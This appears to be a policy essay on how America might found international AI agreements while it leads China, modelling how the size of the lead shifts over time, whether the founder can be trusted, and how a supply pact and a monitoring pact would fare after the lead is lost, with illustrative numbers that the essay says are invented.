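A country can stay 12 months ahead for much longer than 12 months. China has lagged America for years because both countries kept advancing. A founder's position therefore depends on how fast the lead changes. Suppose America is 12 months ahead, a treaty takes 18 months to negotiate, and members then need 36 months to train inspectors and build a reporting system. The inspectors and the system would not be ready until month 54.

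| Change in the lead each month | Lead when talks end (month 18) | Lead when the assets are ready (month 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 1 month | None since month 12 | None |
| Shrinks by a quarter of a month | 7.5 months | None since month 48 |
| Stays the same | 12 months | 12 months |
| Grows by half a month | 21 months | 39 months |

In the top row, America loses its lead before anyone has signed. The founders should therefore begin with a short interim agreement, as Intelsat's founders did, and start building at once. If they sign it in month 3 and build at a steady rate, they will have built a quarter of the assets when the lead ends in month 12, and will need another 27 months to finish. So the interim agreement should first settle who pays for those 27 months, and it should let the work continue without American money. Its rules should also apply to whichever country is ahead, because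 America will find it much harder to get China to agree to this after month 12. Voting shares and the division of benefits can wait for the permanent treaty.

A growing lead gives negotiators more time but changes what is urgent. In the bottom row, America is more than three years ahead by month 54 and has little need to invest in rules for its own decline. A penalty that would restrain America today may seem trivial to it once it is much stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Partners would therefore want limits on America in the first agreement, before it is more tempted to break them. China Books Review warns that China's incentive for sabotage increases the further behind it believes it is, so China might not wait for the negotiations.

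Nobody yet knows which row is closest to the truth. An interim agreement would need the promise that protects America later and the promise that protects others now, and governments may not be able to settle both in three months.

### Would the founder keep its word?

The regime might survive the loss of America's lead even if America became less generous. Monitoring is cheap, and most governments would want to know about a dangerous system whoever built it. Technical organisations have also tended to last. A short lead may even help, because if America expects to be overtaken, it has a reason to want inspection rights in China.

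The case against survival is also strong. The most serious argument is that America could defect while it is still ahead, as it did when it disabled the WTO's appeals court. The 2024 bargain between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons is modest evidence the other way, because Trump later accepted a related limit on military AI.

Partners may also doubt a leader whose advantage is fading. Suppose America gains 5 a year by keeping its promises and could gain 20 once by breaking them, say by cutting off its partners to favour its own companies. If the benefits of cooperation will last ten years, it gains 50 by keeping its promises. If they end with its lead in two years, it gains only 10, and its partners should expect it to cheat. The problem disappears if membership is still worth 5 a year to America after it has been overtaken. The benefits of membership therefore affect whether members can trust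 the founder, as well as whether they stay.

### Two regimes after the lead is gone

In a hypothetical case, America founds two agreements while it is ahead in AI. In the supply pact, members follow American safety rules in return for chips and the best models. In the monitoring pact, members inspect one another's most capable systems and share incident reports. Under either pact, an ordinary member loses 8 units a year to fees and restrictions.

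The supply pact is worth the advantage of American technology over the next best source. The monitoring pact is worth 20 units times the share of the world's most capable systems that its members can inspect. Members leave a pact when it is worth less than 8 units.

| Situation | Supply pact | Monitoring pact |
|---|---|---|
| America leads | 20 | 18 (90 percent of systems) |
| China catches up and stays out | 5 | 10 (50 percent) |
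| China catches up and joins | 5 | 20 (100 percent) |
| Technology spreads to everyone | 1 | 6 (30 percent) |
| China pulls ahead and stays out | 0 | 4 (20 percent) |
| America defects while ahead | 0 | 2 (10 percent) |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on their exact size. The supply pact attracts more support at the start but fails in all the other rows. Its members had accepted its terms to get access, and they can now get something nearly as good elsewhere. The pact could hollow out, continuing only as a set of meetings.

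The monitoring pact does best if China catches up and joins, but it narrowly survives even if China stays out. It fails if China pulls far ahead outside it, or if America leaves while most of the important systems are in American data centres. Shared monitoring therefore protects a regime against its founder's decline much better than against its founder's defection. It also works poorly once models spread widely, because inspectors can check a few large data centres but not everyone who has downloaded a model. Members could still share incident reports and repair their defences together, but they would have lost most of their means of control.

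China would be most likely to join the pact when it and America are roughly equal in AI, because each would then learn about as much as it revealed. While China is behind, it may suspect that inspections are meant to keep it there, and once it is well ahead, it would reveal more than it learned. America's best time to start is earlier, when it can still use its chips to persuade other countries to train inspectors and open their data centres. The founders would then have to keep the pact working until the two countries were roughly equal, and reserve a role in it that China would want.
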